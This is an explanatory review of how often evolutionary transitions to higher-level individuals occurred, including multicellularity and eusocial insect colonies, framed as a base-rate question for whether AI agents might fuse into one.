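# How rare are evolutionary transitions to higher-level individuals, and what does that imply for AI agents?

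## What counts as a transition to a higher-level individual?

An evolutionary transition in individuality is a change after which living things that once reproduced on their own reproduce only as parts of something larger. The cells of an oak or an elephant descend from cells that lived alone. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, descend from free-living bacteria. In both cases the larger whole has become an individual, meaning that natural selection acts on it as a unit. Elephants compete to leave offspring, and whether an elephant's cells leave descendants in later generations depends mostly on whether the elephant does.

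Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI agents that now act separately and compete to fuse into one agent whose parts no longer pursue their own goals, much as cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies. Whether this is a good precedent depends partly on how often such fusions happened and how often creatures that might have fused stayed separate.

### What to count

The modern discussion owes most to *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They saw a pattern shared by otherwise very different events, in which entities "capable of independent replication" before the event could afterwards replicate "only as part of a larger whole". Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, reads this as the criterion they considered most important. They did not think that evolution pushes life towards such transitions.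 In *The major evolutionary transitions*, the article that accompanied the book, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) write that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, and that the evidence does not show that they do.

Biologists had made some lists of these events before then and have made many since. Herron compares eight, the oldest from 1974 and the newest his own. All eight include the multicellular body, the eukaryotic cell (which has a nucleus and mitochondria, and is found in animals, plants and fungi) and the eusocial colony (in which generations overlap, members share the care of the young, and some breed while others help). Six also include the chromosome, which ties together genes that once copied themselves separately. These four are the standard cases.

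The longer 1995 list had eight entries, including the genetic code, sex and human language, which met a second criterion, a change in how organisms store and transmit information. But people who learn to speak do not become parts of a larger reproducing body, and nothing fused when the genetic code arose. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) leave out all three for this reason in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*. Okasha's 2022 paper, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which takes its title from the 1995 book, also leaves them out, along with the switch from RNA to DNA.

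In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, a revision of the theory twenty years on, Szathmáry (2015) still defends the double criterion as "a feature rather than a bug". He has a point, since new individuals have often needed new kinds of inheritance. A body with different tissues works only if a dividing cell can pass on its type to its daughters as well as its genes. But the narrower criterion is the right one for working out how often separate things fused, because a list that mixes fusions with other important events cannot give that frequency.

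Sexual reproduction is hard to classify. The biologist Richard Michod has argued that in species that can reproduce only sexually, the mated pair is the real individual, because neither partner can have offspring alone. Herron disagrees, using the example most favourable to Michod's view that he can find, certain deep-sea anglerfish. The male, which may be half a million times smaller than the female, fuses permanently to her body and shrinks to little more than a gonad. But the female often carries several males, and each would leave more offspring if he had her to himself. If even these partners have conflicting interests, ordinary pairs are poor candidates for higher-level individuals. Szathmáry, too, no longer lists sex as a separate transition and now treats it as part of the origin of the eukaryotic cell.

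### Two steps, and a group that took only one

West and colleagues turn the 1995 criterion into two tests. Members of the group must depend on it to reproduce, and conflict within the group must be slight enough that biologists can treat the group as a single organism with a single interest. Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites pass both. Social aphids pass only the conflict test, because the breeders can still reproduce without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies but fail the conflict test, because between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Humans fail both tests.

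A lineage gets there in two steps. First, individuals form a cooperative group. Then the group turns into an integrated whole, as members take on different tasks, come to rely on one another and coordinate what they do by signals. (Szathmáry, following the biologist Andrew Bourke, prefers three phases, with a period in which the group merely holds together in between.)

Many groups take the first step towards becoming a higher-level individual but go no further. The dictyostelid slime moulds are the textbook example. They live as single cells, and can do so for many generations. When conditions turn harsh, the cells gather and build a fruiting body, a structure that helps to disperse their spores. The cells benefit from this cooperation, but they don't need the group to reproduce in ordinary conditions. There is also enough conflict within the group for selection to favour cheats, cells that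 benefit from the fruiting body but contribute less than their share to it. Some groups do get past this point, chiefly because of how they form and how closely related their members are, but those factors are not part of the definition.

Neither test gives a clear cutoff. Dependence that looks permanent can end, as it did in some parasites that lost their mitochondria entirely. Conflict never quite disappears either. In some plants, genes outside the cell nucleus make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes spread but hinders the others. Every organism also depends on others in some way. A male lion needs a lioness to mate with and zebras to eat. West and colleagues therefore apply the test of dependence to a defined group, such as the cells of a lion, and ask whether its members could reproduce if the group broke up.

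Okasha warns against seeing the slime mould as an animal in the making, because moderate cooperation may simply be stable. Herron makes the same point about intermediate cases in general. Biologists often treat moderate cooperation as a stage on the way to a full transition, and one of them, Stephen Stearns, has tentatively suggested that humans have "stalled" part-way. Whether slime moulds are stable makes a large difference to a count of transitions. If they are, they count as cases in which fusion did not happen, but if they are still on the way to a full transition, they are unfinished cases and tell us little about how often groups fail to fuse.

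### Like joins like, or unlike joins unlike

In a 1997 review of the 1995 book, the biologist David Queller noted that the fusions it described were of two kinds. In a fraternal transition, the units that join are of the same kind and usually close relatives, like the cells of a body or the ants of a colony. In an egalitarian transition, the units are of different kinds. The prime example is the eukaryotic cell, which arose from a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a single-celled organism from a separate branch of life.

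The two sorts differ in what the partners gain and in what limits conflict between them. Szathmáry argues that relatives who stay together gain at first from numbers alone, and only later divide the work between them. West and colleagues point out that the advantages of having different cell types may therefore not explain why cells of one species first clumped together, since the types came afterwards. Partners from different species, by contrast, bring different abilities from the start.

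In a fraternal transition, kinship is mainly what limits conflict. A worker ant that rears its mother's young passes on copies of its own genes through them, so selection can favour workers that never breed. Kinship could not have led a bacterium to help an archaeon, because the two were too distantly related. In that kind of transition, both partners keep reproducing, and conflict is limited because neither reproduces at the other's expense. Mitochondria, for instance, still divide, but only inside the cell.

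### What a base rate needs

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a stated class of cases, before anyone takes into account what is special about the case at hand. The arithmetic could hardly be simpler. If *k* transitions happened among *n* lineages, and each lineage had *t* years in which to make one, the rate is

*k* / (*n* × *t*)

per lineage per year. The trouble is that someone has to choose what goes into each letter. The count *k* depends on the criterion for a transition, *n* on which lineages belong to the class, and *t* on when the clock starts. The origin of multicellular life shows how much hangs on these choices.

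Estimates of how many times multicellularity evolved can differ because they use different criteria, even if no one has misread the fossils. The opinion article *What Do We Mean by Multicellularity?* (2021) brings together estimates that differ for this reason. If any lasting clump of cells counts, multicellularity arose in at least 25 lineages. If the cells must also stay connected, communicate and cooperate, it arose several times in bacteria and ten times outside them: once in animals, three times in fungi and six times among the algae, the group from which land plants descend. Okasha cites a figure of at least sixteen.

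Now keep the ten and change the span of time. McConwell (2017), in *Individuality, the Major Transitions, and the Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, dates the partnership that produced the eukaryotic cell to about 1.5 billion years ago, and the earliest evidence of any multicellular life to between 3 and 3.5 billion. Start the clock at the eukaryotic cell, and ten origins come to one every 150 million years. Start it at the earliest evidence, and they come to one every 300 to 350 million. The slower figure is a bad one for most purposes, because on these dates it includes at least 1.5 billion years in which there were no eukaryotic cells to do the joining. (Both figures are for the whole planet. A rate per lineage would be far lower, and would need a count of all the single-celled lineages that ever had the chance.)

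The estimated rate of transitions depends most on which class of cases is counted. Some cells form groups by staying together after they divide, and others, such as slime moulds, by gathering from separate places. West and colleagues find that obligate multicellularity, the kind a lineage cannot do without, evolved repeatedly in the first type of group but never in the second. An average across both types would therefore be misleading for slime moulds. A conditional base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs among cases that meet a stated condition, is more useful.

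Another mistake is to count only the transitions that had large consequences. Szathmáry calls some transitions limited because they have the usual features but never led to a large number of new species. He describes them as potentially major transitions that have "remained in bud so far", and includes *Paulinella*, an amoeba that took in a photosynthetic bacterium relatively recently and kept it. Herron wants such cases counted with the rest, and he is surely right. Whether a new kind of individual arose is a separate question from how far it later spread, and leaving out the obscure cases turns a census of the known cases into a biased sample. Counting only the famous fusions would also make fusion look like a surer route to success than it was.

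### One class or several?

All this assumes that transitions are similar enough to count together, and philosophers of biology disagree about that. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, sorts them into three camps and regards the debate as unsettled. Szathmáry's camp keeps both of the 1995 criteria. Okasha and Herron keep only the one about new individuals, and think the transitions that meet it form a natural kind, a set of events with a real likeness. Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell would give up on a single class and speak of various kinds of turning points.

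McConwell gives the most developed argument against the view that all transitions are of one kind. She starts from contingency, the dependence of evolution on chance and on what happened earlier. She argues that because the mechanisms that cause transitions are themselves products of evolution, and contingent evolution produces diverse results, we should expect several kinds of transition with no property common to all of them. One of her examples is the Great Oxidation Event of about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria released enough oxygen to change the planet. O'Malley counts it among the major transitions, and it may have involved none of the cooperation or control of conflict involved in the evolution of bodies.

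McConwell's objection is persuasive against the long list of 1995 but much weaker against the short one. She groups fraternal and egalitarian transitions as a single kind, because both produce a new individual and involve cooperation and the control of conflict. Her remaining objection is that this grouping doesn't explain how the transitions happen, just as knowing that dogs, birds and lizards all have legs to run with doesn't explain how any of those legs are built.

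Okasha shares some of that worry, but he thinks the transitions probably do form one natural kind, with the two sub-kinds Queller distinguished. He leaves open whether a general theory of them would explain much. The first cell, the first eukaryotic cell and the first insect colony have something in common, but a biologist won't learn how the first cell got its membrane by studying insect colonies.

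O'Malley and Powell raise a problem that matters more for counting. Even the short list combines events that happened many times, such as the origin of multicellularity, with the origin of the eukaryotic cell, which as far as anyone knows happened once. Herron accepts this but does not see it as a problem, because the definition never required transitions to be either repeated or unique. That seems right as a defence of the category, but it does not justify a pooled rate, because averaging something that happened a couple of dozen times with something that happened once does not give the frequency of either.

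## How many times has multicellular life evolved?

Multicellular life has evolved from single cells dozens of times. An origin counts as independent if the lineage did not inherit multicellularity from an ancestor. Biologists' published counts of independent origins range from about six to nearly a hundred, mostly because they use different criteria, and otherwise because they know little about many algae, fungi and amoebae.

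### Six counts

The most quoted figure is "at least 25" times. Grosberg and Strathmann (2007) popularized it in *The Evolution of Multicellularity* with a family tree of the eukaryotes. The tree marked every branch with at least some multicellular members, even where the cells live alone most of the time and gather only occasionally. Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on multicellularity, trace the figure to a 2004 analysis of a 2003 tree, and they think the true number is probably far higher.

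*Diversity of 'simple' multicellular eukaryotes* (Lamża, 2023) gives the first full list with clear criteria, identifying 45 independent multicellular lineages. Lamża sorts them into six types by how they become multicellular. In the best-known type, which includes animals, cells divide but don't separate. In other types, cross-walls divide a thread with many nuclei into compartments, or amoebae crawl together. For many lineages the data were too poor to decide whether to count them, and Lamża thinks the real total is close to a hundred.

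Gavrilov-Zimin (2023), in *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity*, estimates that multicellularity evolved at least 50 times among the eukaryotes and at least several dozen more times among the prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells have no nucleus). He counts an organism as multicellular only if it must grow a body of many cells before it can reproduce, and if its only single-celled stages are spores, eggs, sperm and the like, which neither feed nor multiply on their own. This test is stricter than Lamża's but gives a higher minimum, probably because the two divide up the algae and fungi differently. Many genera of algae contain single-celled, colonial and fully multicellular species, and Gavrilov-Zimin calls his total very approximate.

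Other counts are much lower. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (Fisher, Shik and Boomsma, 2020) uses 14 independent transitions, but they come from a sample of 139 species for a statistical comparison, not a census. *The many roads to and from multicellularity* (Niklas and Newman, 2019) gets 11 by requiring that the cells signal to one another and that the organism have a form its offspring inherit.

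The count is lowest for complex bodies, which have a three-dimensional organisation, communicating cells and differentiated tissues. Macmillan's *The Phylogenetic Distribution of Multicellular Organisms*, part of a biology textbook, lists at least six origins: one each in animals, land plants, red algae and brown algae such as kelp, and two in fungi.

| Source | Independent origins | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
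| Lamża | 45 in eukaryotes, perhaps near 100 in truth | Any of six ways of forming a many-celled body, including gathering |
| Gavrilov-Zimin | At least 50 in eukaryotes, several dozen in prokaryotes | The organism reproduces only after it has grown a many-celled body |
| Grosberg and Strathmann | At least 25 | Some members of the branch are multicellular, if only at times |
| Fisher and colleagues | 14 | Separate eukaryotic lineages in a sample of 139 species |
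| Niklas and Newman | 11 in eukaryotes | Cells signal to one another and the form is heritable |
| Macmillan | At least 6 | Complex bodies with interior cells and differentiated tissues |

### What the stricter tests remove

Whether dictyostelid slime moulds count as multicellular depends on the test used. Grosberg and Strathmann count them because their cells gather into a fruiting body, as do Fisher and colleagues. Niklas and Newman include them only conditionally, because the amoebae are multicellular for just part of their lives. The slime moulds account for the difference between Niklas and Newman's eleven origins and the ten non-bacterial origins in *What Do We Mean by Multicellularity?* Gavrilov-Zimin excludes them. Each spore releases a cell that feeds and divides alone, so he regards the fruiting body as a gathering of independent organisms.

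Even with a fixed definition, biologists find more such groups as they look harder. Macmillan gives four groups of eukaryotes that become multicellular by gathering. *The Acrasis kona genome and developmental transcriptomes reveal deep origins*, a study of another slime mould, gives eight. It describes this as probably an undercount, because most of the fruiting bodies are too small to spot in the field and many species may not gather readily in the laboratory. Most of the eight groups consist of a few closely related species whose nearest relatives never gather, which suggests that lineages gain and lose this behaviour.

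The volvocine green algae range from the single-celled *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox*, a hollow ball with just two types of cell. Gavrilov-Zimin counts *Volvox*, which grows from an egg through an embryo, as multicellular. He excludes *Scenedesmus*, a green alga from outside the volvocines, because each cell in its colonies can feed and reproduce by itself. In Macmillan's scheme, a hollow ball of little-differentiated cells is simple, so even *Volvox* does not count as a complex body.

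The effect is very large across the green algae as a whole. Niklas and Newman's count of eleven origins includes only two for the green algae and land plants combined. Ratcliff and colleagues cite work that finds at least 25 in the green algae alone, as many as in the well-known estimate for all eukaryotes.

Fungi raise a different difficulty because it isn't obvious what their cells are. A fungus grows as threads in which nuclei multiply, with or without walls forming between them. Macmillan treats an undivided thread as one large cell with many nuclei, like the seaweeds *Codium* and *Caulerpa* and some single-celled creatures of the deep sea floor that grow 10 to 20 centimetres long. Lamża counts the threads as multicellular once walls divide them. Fisher and colleagues treat all fungi as one lineage, with only three species in their data, and admit that fungi don't fit well into either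 of their categories, clonal and aggregative groups. Niklas and Newman count three origins of multicellularity in fungi.

Ratcliff and colleagues cite eight to eleven origins of complex bodies within the fungi, far more than Macmillan's two. But those fungi were already threads of many cells, and they used the same sets of genes each time. The larger number therefore shows that organisms that were already multicellular could evolve complex bodies repeatedly, not that single cells did so from scratch eight to eleven times.

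A count limited to eukaryotes leaves out filamentous cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria that grow as chains of cells. They easily pass Gavrilov-Zimin's test, and some have specialised cells for fixing nitrogen. They also show why the multicellular groups alive today are a poor guide to the number of origins. Schirrmeister, Antonelli and Bagheri (2011), in *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*, compared one gene in 58 cyanobacteria, half of them single-celled, and worked out the likely form of their ancestors on 10,000 possible family trees. They found that most living cyanobacteria, including most of the single-celled ones, had multicellular ancestors. Lineages had returned to single cells at least five times, and at least one had then become multicellular again.

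A single gene is weak evidence for events more than two billion years old, so the exact number of reversals could change. It is safer to conclude that a lineage that is single-celled today may once have been multicellular, and that a count of living groups will miss this.

### Bacteria and archaea

Bacteria have become multicellular in several ways besides the cyanobacterial filament. Myxobacteria gather into structures large enough to see, much as slime moulds do. *Streptomyces*, a soil bacterium, grows as branching threads and produces spores at the ends of some of them. But no bacterium has evolved a large body with distinct tissues.

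Until recently, biologists knew of hardly any multicellular archaea. *Cellular differentiation into hyphae and spores in halophilic archaea* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) describes some from salt lakes in Xinjiang, western China. The first strain grows as branching threads, some of which rise into the air and break up into spores, much as in *Streptomyces*. The spores survive heating to 70 °C, ten degrees more than the threads can survive. Five more strains from nearby lakes and one previously known species from India develop in a similar way.

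All seven belong to one branch of the salt-loving archaea and share 61 genes that their relatives lack, so they probably represent a single origin of multicellularity. The team put a group of genes from the archaeon into a *Streptomyces* mutant that could no longer form threads properly, and the mutant formed threads again. The two organisms seem to rely partly on related machinery, although their lineages separated very early in the history of life.

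In *Tissue-Like Multicellular Development Triggered by Mechanical Compression in Archaea*, Rados, Leland and colleagues (2025) report another form of multicellularity, which they found by accident while pressing *Haloferax volcanii*, a salt-loving archaeon, under pads of stiff gel. The squeezed cells stopped dividing but kept growing. After about twelve hours, each one split into many cells at once and became a flat sheet of tissue, with tall, stiff cells in the middle and softer ones around the edge. When the researchers washed liquid under the pad, cells broke away and swam off singly.

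The team then squeezed 52 species of salt-loving archaea from 14 genera, and 61.6 per cent of them formed tissue. Three other strains formed clumps. Rados and colleagues conclude that the ability to form tissue arose early in the group and that some species later lost it, so the roughly 30 species that form tissue may represent only one origin of multicellularity. Even that origin would not count under Gavrilov-Zimin's test, because the cells feed and divide on their own when they are not being squeezed.

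These archaea also make it less clear what it means to call a species single-celled, since *Haloferax volcanii* appeared single-celled until researchers squeezed it. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about baker's yeast, which has several multicellular forms that biologists often overlook. They expect that their own data miss many lineages that are only sometimes multicellular.

### How many groups never did it?

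To turn a count of origins into a base rate, one also needs the cases in which nothing happened. Macmillan reports a survey of 119 major groups of eukaryotes. In 83 of them every member is single-celled. The other 36 have some members with at least simple multicellularity, mostly threads, sheets or hollow balls. With six for complex bodies, the arithmetic is

36 / 119 ≈ 30 per cent with any multicellular members

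6 / 119 ≈ 5 per cent with complex bodies

6 / 36 ≈ 17 per cent, or about one in six, going from simple to complex.

(The six includes the fungi twice. If they are one group, the last two figures drop to 4 per cent and one in seven.)

The share in the first line, 30 per cent, depends on how taxonomists drew the groups, which is one reason not to read it as the chance that a group of single-celled organisms will become multicellular. If taxonomists had split each of the 83 single-celled groups in two, the survey would have 202 groups and the share with multicellular members would fall to 18 per cent, although the history of life would be the same. The one-in-six figure would not change, because it doesn't depend on the single-celled groups, but redrawing the boundaries of the algae or fungi would change it.

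The groups also differ hugely in age and size, and an old group with many species has had far more opportunities to evolve multicellularity than a young one with few. A group counts the same whether all its members are multicellular or only a few species are colonial, and whether multicellularity evolved in it once or ten times. The 30 per cent is the share of surviving groups in which multicellularity has evolved at least once. The chance of it evolving in any one lineage in any one million years must be far smaller.

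Shared ancestry also makes it harder to estimate how often multicellularity evolves. Grosberg and Strathmann point out that single-celled ancestors probably already had much of what a body needs, such as ways for cells to stick together, signal and die on cue. Related groups inherited these traits, so the 119 groups are not independent samples.

Most lineages that became multicellular stayed simple, and this finding is more secure than the exact percentages. In *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, Madhani and Nejad Kourki (2024) count up to 45 origins of multicellularity in the broad sense and at most 11 of complex multicellularity, of which they call only animals and plants uncontroversial. On these figures, between one in 22 and one in four origins were complex. The upper figure is too high, because the 11 include slime moulds, which most biologists would not call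 complex.

Dependence on the group is what matters for a transition in individuality, so the relevant count is of lineages with obligate multicellularity, in which cells exist only as parts of a larger organism. Fisher and colleagues found it in seven of fourteen multicellular lineages. These were six of the eight that began in water and one of the six that began on land, the fungi. The data also quantify the contrast that West and colleagues found between ways of forming a group. Seven of the ten lineages whose cells stay together after division became obligately multicellular, while none of the four whose groups form when separate cells gather did.

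The success rate for multicellular lineages in general is certainly below half, because the data leave out so many lineages that are multicellular only part of the time. Fisher and colleagues think they are unlikely to have missed obligate lineages, because large and complex organisms are hard to overlook. That is hard to reconcile with Gavrilov-Zimin's count of fifty, since he also excludes organisms whose cells can live and reproduce alone. At least part of the difference arises because Fisher and colleagues count a whole branch, such as the fungi, once, while he tries to count the separate origins within it, so seven is best treated as a minimum.

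### When the origins happened

Grosberg and Strathmann take threads and mats in rocks 3 to 3.5 billion years old as the first evidence of multicellular life. Some of them look like modern cyanobacteria, but Schirrmeister and colleagues caution that no clear evidence links the threads to cyanobacteria and that other researchers have questioned whether some of the oldest fossils are remains of living things. Later evidence is firmer, and Knoll (2022), in *Foreword*, writes that cyanobacteria have been obligately multicellular for at least 2.5 billion years. He cites 1.5-billion-year-old fossils of their specialised cells, while Grosberg and Strathmann report signs of such cells from more than 2 billion years ago.

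Simple multicellular eukaryotes appear in rocks between 1.8 and 1.6 billion years old. They include the fossils from northern China described in *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China*. If these really are eukaryotes, McConwell's date for the first eukaryotic cell is too late, and the rate calculated from it, one origin every 150 million years, is slightly too high.

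The groups that later produced complex bodies left their first traces over the following billion years. The Chuanlinggou study lists a probable red alga from about 1.05 billion years ago, a probable green alga from about 950 million years ago and a possible fungus from about 890 million years ago. For the line that led to land plants, Madhani and Nejad Kourki cite genetic comparisons that put the start of multicellularity around a billion years ago. They warn that the early algal fossils have shapes simple enough for unrelated organisms to have evolved them independently.

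*Cryogenian Origins of Multicellularity in Archaeplastida* presents a dated family tree of red algae, green algae and land plants that points to a later expansion. In this tree, the multicellular red algae and the branch that includes land plants diversified between 720 and 635 million years ago, when ice covered much of the planet. Several groups of green algae became multicellular separately, and some diversified much later. The sea lettuces and their relatives, for example, did so between 364 and 237 million years ago. The early fossils are compatible with this later expansion if the first multicellular algae remained few for hundreds of millions of years.

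Molecular clocks, which estimate dates from the genetic differences between living species, tend to date the origin of animals too early, while fossils tend to date it too late because the first members of a group rarely leave any. *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* reports clock dates from before the great glaciations, more than 720 million years ago, and early fossils from a warm interval between the glaciations and from after they ended. The dictyostelid slime moulds are 300 to 600 million years old, which is old for a group whose multicellular bodies form when separate cells gather.

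Simple multicellularity was therefore already ancient when large bodies became common. More complex eukaryotes appear in the fossil record around 600 million years ago, and Knoll notes that plants, animals, mushrooms and seaweeds have been characteristic of life for only the last 15 per cent of its history.

### A minor major transition?

Grosberg and Strathmann call multicellularity "a minor major transition" because they think it was relatively easy. Besides its repeated origins, they note that some bacteria and algae switch between single-celled and multicellular life in response to their surroundings, so the change needn't involve much new genetic machinery. Single-celled species have also repeatedly become multicellular in laboratory cultures. Most multicellular organisms grow from a single cell, so their cells are nearly identical genetically and have little to compete over. *The first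 major transition* (2026), a paper on the origin of life, also calls such transitions relatively easy because multicellularity and eusociality each arose several times, and describes them as "business as usual" compared with the origin of life.

In 2003, Szathmáry and the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert argued that becoming multicellular was not difficult, since it had happened more than twenty times. But they counted only three lineages that had produced complex organisms (plants, animals and fungi), and wrote, "Three hits in 3.5 billion years are not that many." Grosberg and Strathmann answer that three is almost certainly too few, because Szathmáry and Wolpert's "plants" include red and brown algae, which became complex independently.

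They are right about the algae, but the rate also depends on the starting date. Three origins in 3.5 billion years average one every 1.2 billion years. Six origins in the 1.63 billion years since the Chinese fossils average one every 270 million. If the fungi produced complex bodies eight to eleven times, the total rises to between 12 and 15, or one every 110 to 135 million years. But those fungal origins happened within a group that was already multicellular and used the same genes, so they are weak evidence of how often a new lineage would evolve complex bodies.

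The correction makes complex life look less rare. Still, forming a group of attached cells was easy, and only a small minority of lineages turned one into a complex body. Grosberg and Strathmann concede that there seem to be obstacles to complexity that biologists understand less well, so the two sides disagree less than their phrases suggest.

The size of this minority depends on the definition of complexity, which is a little imprecise. Knoll calls an organism complex if it has tissues or organs that carry food, oxygen and signals to cells too deep in the body to get them by diffusion. This criterion works well for plants, kelps, large fungi and most animals. It works less well for the more elaborate red algae, which are large and have several cell types but lack much of this internal transport. Knoll is also unsure about *Trichoplax*, a very simple living animal, and about the earliest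 fossil animals, which may have been little more than two layers of cells around a filling of fluid or gel. Borderline cases like these could change the total by one or two.

None of the candidates for complexity is a bacterium or an archaeon. Ratcliff and colleagues estimate that multicellular bacteria appeared between 600 million and a billion years before multicellular eukaryotes, yet no bacterium has evolved a complex body. One suggestion is that the way eukaryotes control their genes makes it easier to produce many types of cell from one genome, but biologists have not agreed on an explanation. A base rate for complex bodies should therefore start from multicellular eukaryotes, since including bacteria would make complexity look much rarer than it was among eukaryotes.

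## How many times have animals evolved eusocial colonies?

Insects have become eusocial between 11 and 19 times, according to published counts, and a few shrimps and mole-rats have too. The term "superorganism" is stricter, covering only colonies whose workers belong to a distinct caste for life and cannot take over the breeders' full role. Such colonies have evolved about four to six times. This smaller count is the better one to compare with the obligate multicellularity of plants and animals, because in both cases the parts can no longer go back to breeding alone.

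### A paper wasp and a honeybee

The standard three-part definition of eusociality (shared care of the young, a division between breeders and helpers, and overlapping generations) comes from a 1971 book by Edward O. Wilson. Suzanne Batra had coined the word five years earlier with a narrower meaning, to describe certain ground-nesting sweat bees in which a mother survives to work alongside her grown daughters. These bees have no physically distinct castes.

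The superorganism is an older idea. In 1911 the ant specialist William Morton Wheeler argued that an insect colony is itself an organism if its queens and workers have different bodies. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, want biologists to return to Wheeler's version because they think Wilson's definition groups very different societies together.

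*Polistes* paper wasps and honeybees both fit Wilson's definition. In a paper wasp colony, one female lays most of the eggs while others forage and feed the larvae. But the helpers can still mate and raise young of both sexes. They often challenge the dominant female, and compete for her place if she disappears. David Queller and Joan Strassmann, whom Boomsma and Gawne quote, wrote that if such a colony is an organism, its body parts are "elbowing and kneeing each other aside, each vying to become a gonad".

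A honeybee becomes either a queen or a worker early in her development and stays one for life. Workers never mate. Because male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, a worker can sometimes produce sons, but she cannot normally replace the queen as a mother of daughters. The queen is just as dependent, since she can't start a new nest without a swarm of workers. (A bumblebee or yellowjacket queen does start her nest alone, but she has to raise workers before the colony can produce new queens and males.)

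### Where and when it happened

Ants and termites, the most familiar eusocial animals apart from honeybees, resemble each other but are not close relatives. *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* describes termites as social cockroaches with a single common ancestor. Ants evolved from predatory wasps. Bees became eusocial several times. Most of the dates below come from *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees*, which bases them on family trees calibrated with fossils. The last column shows which groups Boomsma and Gawne accept as superorganisms.

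| Group | When eusociality arose (millions of years ago) | Superorganisms? |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | 150 to 230 | Higher termites only |
| Ants | 115 to 135 | Yes |
| Vespid wasps (one or two origins) | Probably about 100 | Yellowjackets and their close relatives only |
| Corbiculate bees, such as honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees | 78 to 95 | Yes |
| Allodapine bees | 41 to 65 | No |
| Sweat bees (three origins) | 12 to 29 | No |
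| Gall-forming thrips | Less than 10 | No |

The range for termites is wide because *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* gives 180 to 230 million years, while *Hemimetabolous genomes reveal molecular basis of termite eusociality* gives about 150 million. Fossils don't resolve this difference. According to *Termite colonies from mid-Cretaceous Myanmar demonstrate their early eusocial lifestyle*, some of the oldest termite fossils are wings from England about 130 million years old, and termites with distinct castes appear somewhat later in Burmese amber. The wasp date is also uncertain because it comes from a single fossil nest, which gives only a minimum age.

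A few other animals form eusocial colonies. Some aphids that live in galls, which are growths they induce on plants, have a soldier caste. Several snapping shrimps of the genus *Synalpheus* form colonies inside sponges, and naked and Damaraland mole-rats form them underground. Thousands of species of bark and ambrosia beetles live in dead wood, which soon decays, but one Australian species tunnels into living eucalyptus trees. In *One Giant Leap*, Wilson (2008) reports that its tunnels may last 37 years, long enough for generations to live together, and that it is the only one of these beetles known to be eusocial. Boomsma and Gawne regard it as a possible but unconfirmed superorganism.

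### Why the totals differ

Wilson gives a minimum of seven origins among the stinging wasps, bees and ants, a figure from his 2005 paper with Bert Hölldobler. The table's rows for those insects add up to seven or eight. *Genes involved in convergent evolution of eusociality in bees* (Woodard, Fischman and colleagues, 2011) gives at least 11 for all insects, but *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* gives at least 11 for the Hymenoptera alone, the order that contains wasps, bees and ants. These are all minimums, so they don't strictly contradict one another.

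*No Evidence That Haplodiploidy Favours the Evolution of Eusociality* (Bonifacii, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent counts because it applies three definitions of eusociality to the same family tree of more than 5,000 insect species. It reconstructs the most likely state of each ancestor and counts an origin wherever a eusocial descendant followed a non-eusocial ancestor. The broadest definition, which requires shared care of the young and a division between breeders and helpers but not overlapping generations, gives 16 origins. If individuals must also become fixed in a caste before they mature, the count is 19, and for superorganisms it is 6.

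The second definition gives more origins than the first even though it is stricter. This can happen when fixed castes evolve more than once after a single origin of helping. If helping evolved once in an ancestor, and three of its descendants later evolved fixed castes separately, the broad definition would give one origin and the stricter one three. Scoring mistakes may also have inflated the count of 19, because Bonifacii and colleagues found early-fixed castes hard to score reliably, and wrongly classified species can look like extra origins. They describe all their counts as indicative, since the tree includes only species for which they had data.

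The origins are also very unevenly spread. The Hymenoptera make up 6 to 8 per cent of insect diversity but probably account for more origins than all other insects combined. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton suggested that the cause might be haplodiploidy, in which males develop from unfertilised eggs and females from fertilised ones. If the mother mates only once, a female's relatedness to her full sisters is 0.75, while her relatedness to her own daughters is 0.5, so she might pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than by raising daughters. But her relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25, which can cancel the advantage.

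Joshi and Wiens (2023), in *Does haplodiploidy help drive the evolution of insect eusociality?*, found support for Hamilton's idea with two of their three methods. Bonifacii and colleagues think this support is probably an illusion. Haplodiploidy arose once at the base of the Hymenoptera, so all the eusocial origins in that order count as one piece of evidence about its effect. Bonifacii's team found ten separate origins of haplodiploidy across the insects and compared each haplodiploid group with a close relative that lacked it. Eusociality was more common in the haplodiploid group in three pairs, more common in the other group in one, and no different in six. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a weak effect.

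This matters for a base rate whatever the true cause is. Wasps, bees and ants inherited many shared traits that could favour colonies, such as a sting for defending a nest and long care of the young. They are therefore not independent trials, and neither are the multicellular lineages that inherited sticky, signalling cells from the same ancestors.

### Four superorganisms, or six

Boomsma and Gawne list four groups that independently became superorganisms: the ants, the corbiculate bees, the vespine wasps (which include yellowjackets) and the higher termites. Using a similar definition, Bonifacii and colleagues find four origins among haplodiploid insects and two among the rest, one more in each category than on the older list. *Multicellularity in animals* repeats the list of four but names termites in general. The narrower wording seems better because termite species differ in whether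 their workers can breed. *Changes of division of labour along the eusociality spectrum in termites* describes species that live inside the wood they eat, whose workers can still develop into any form, including breeders, and foraging species whose workers are sterile.

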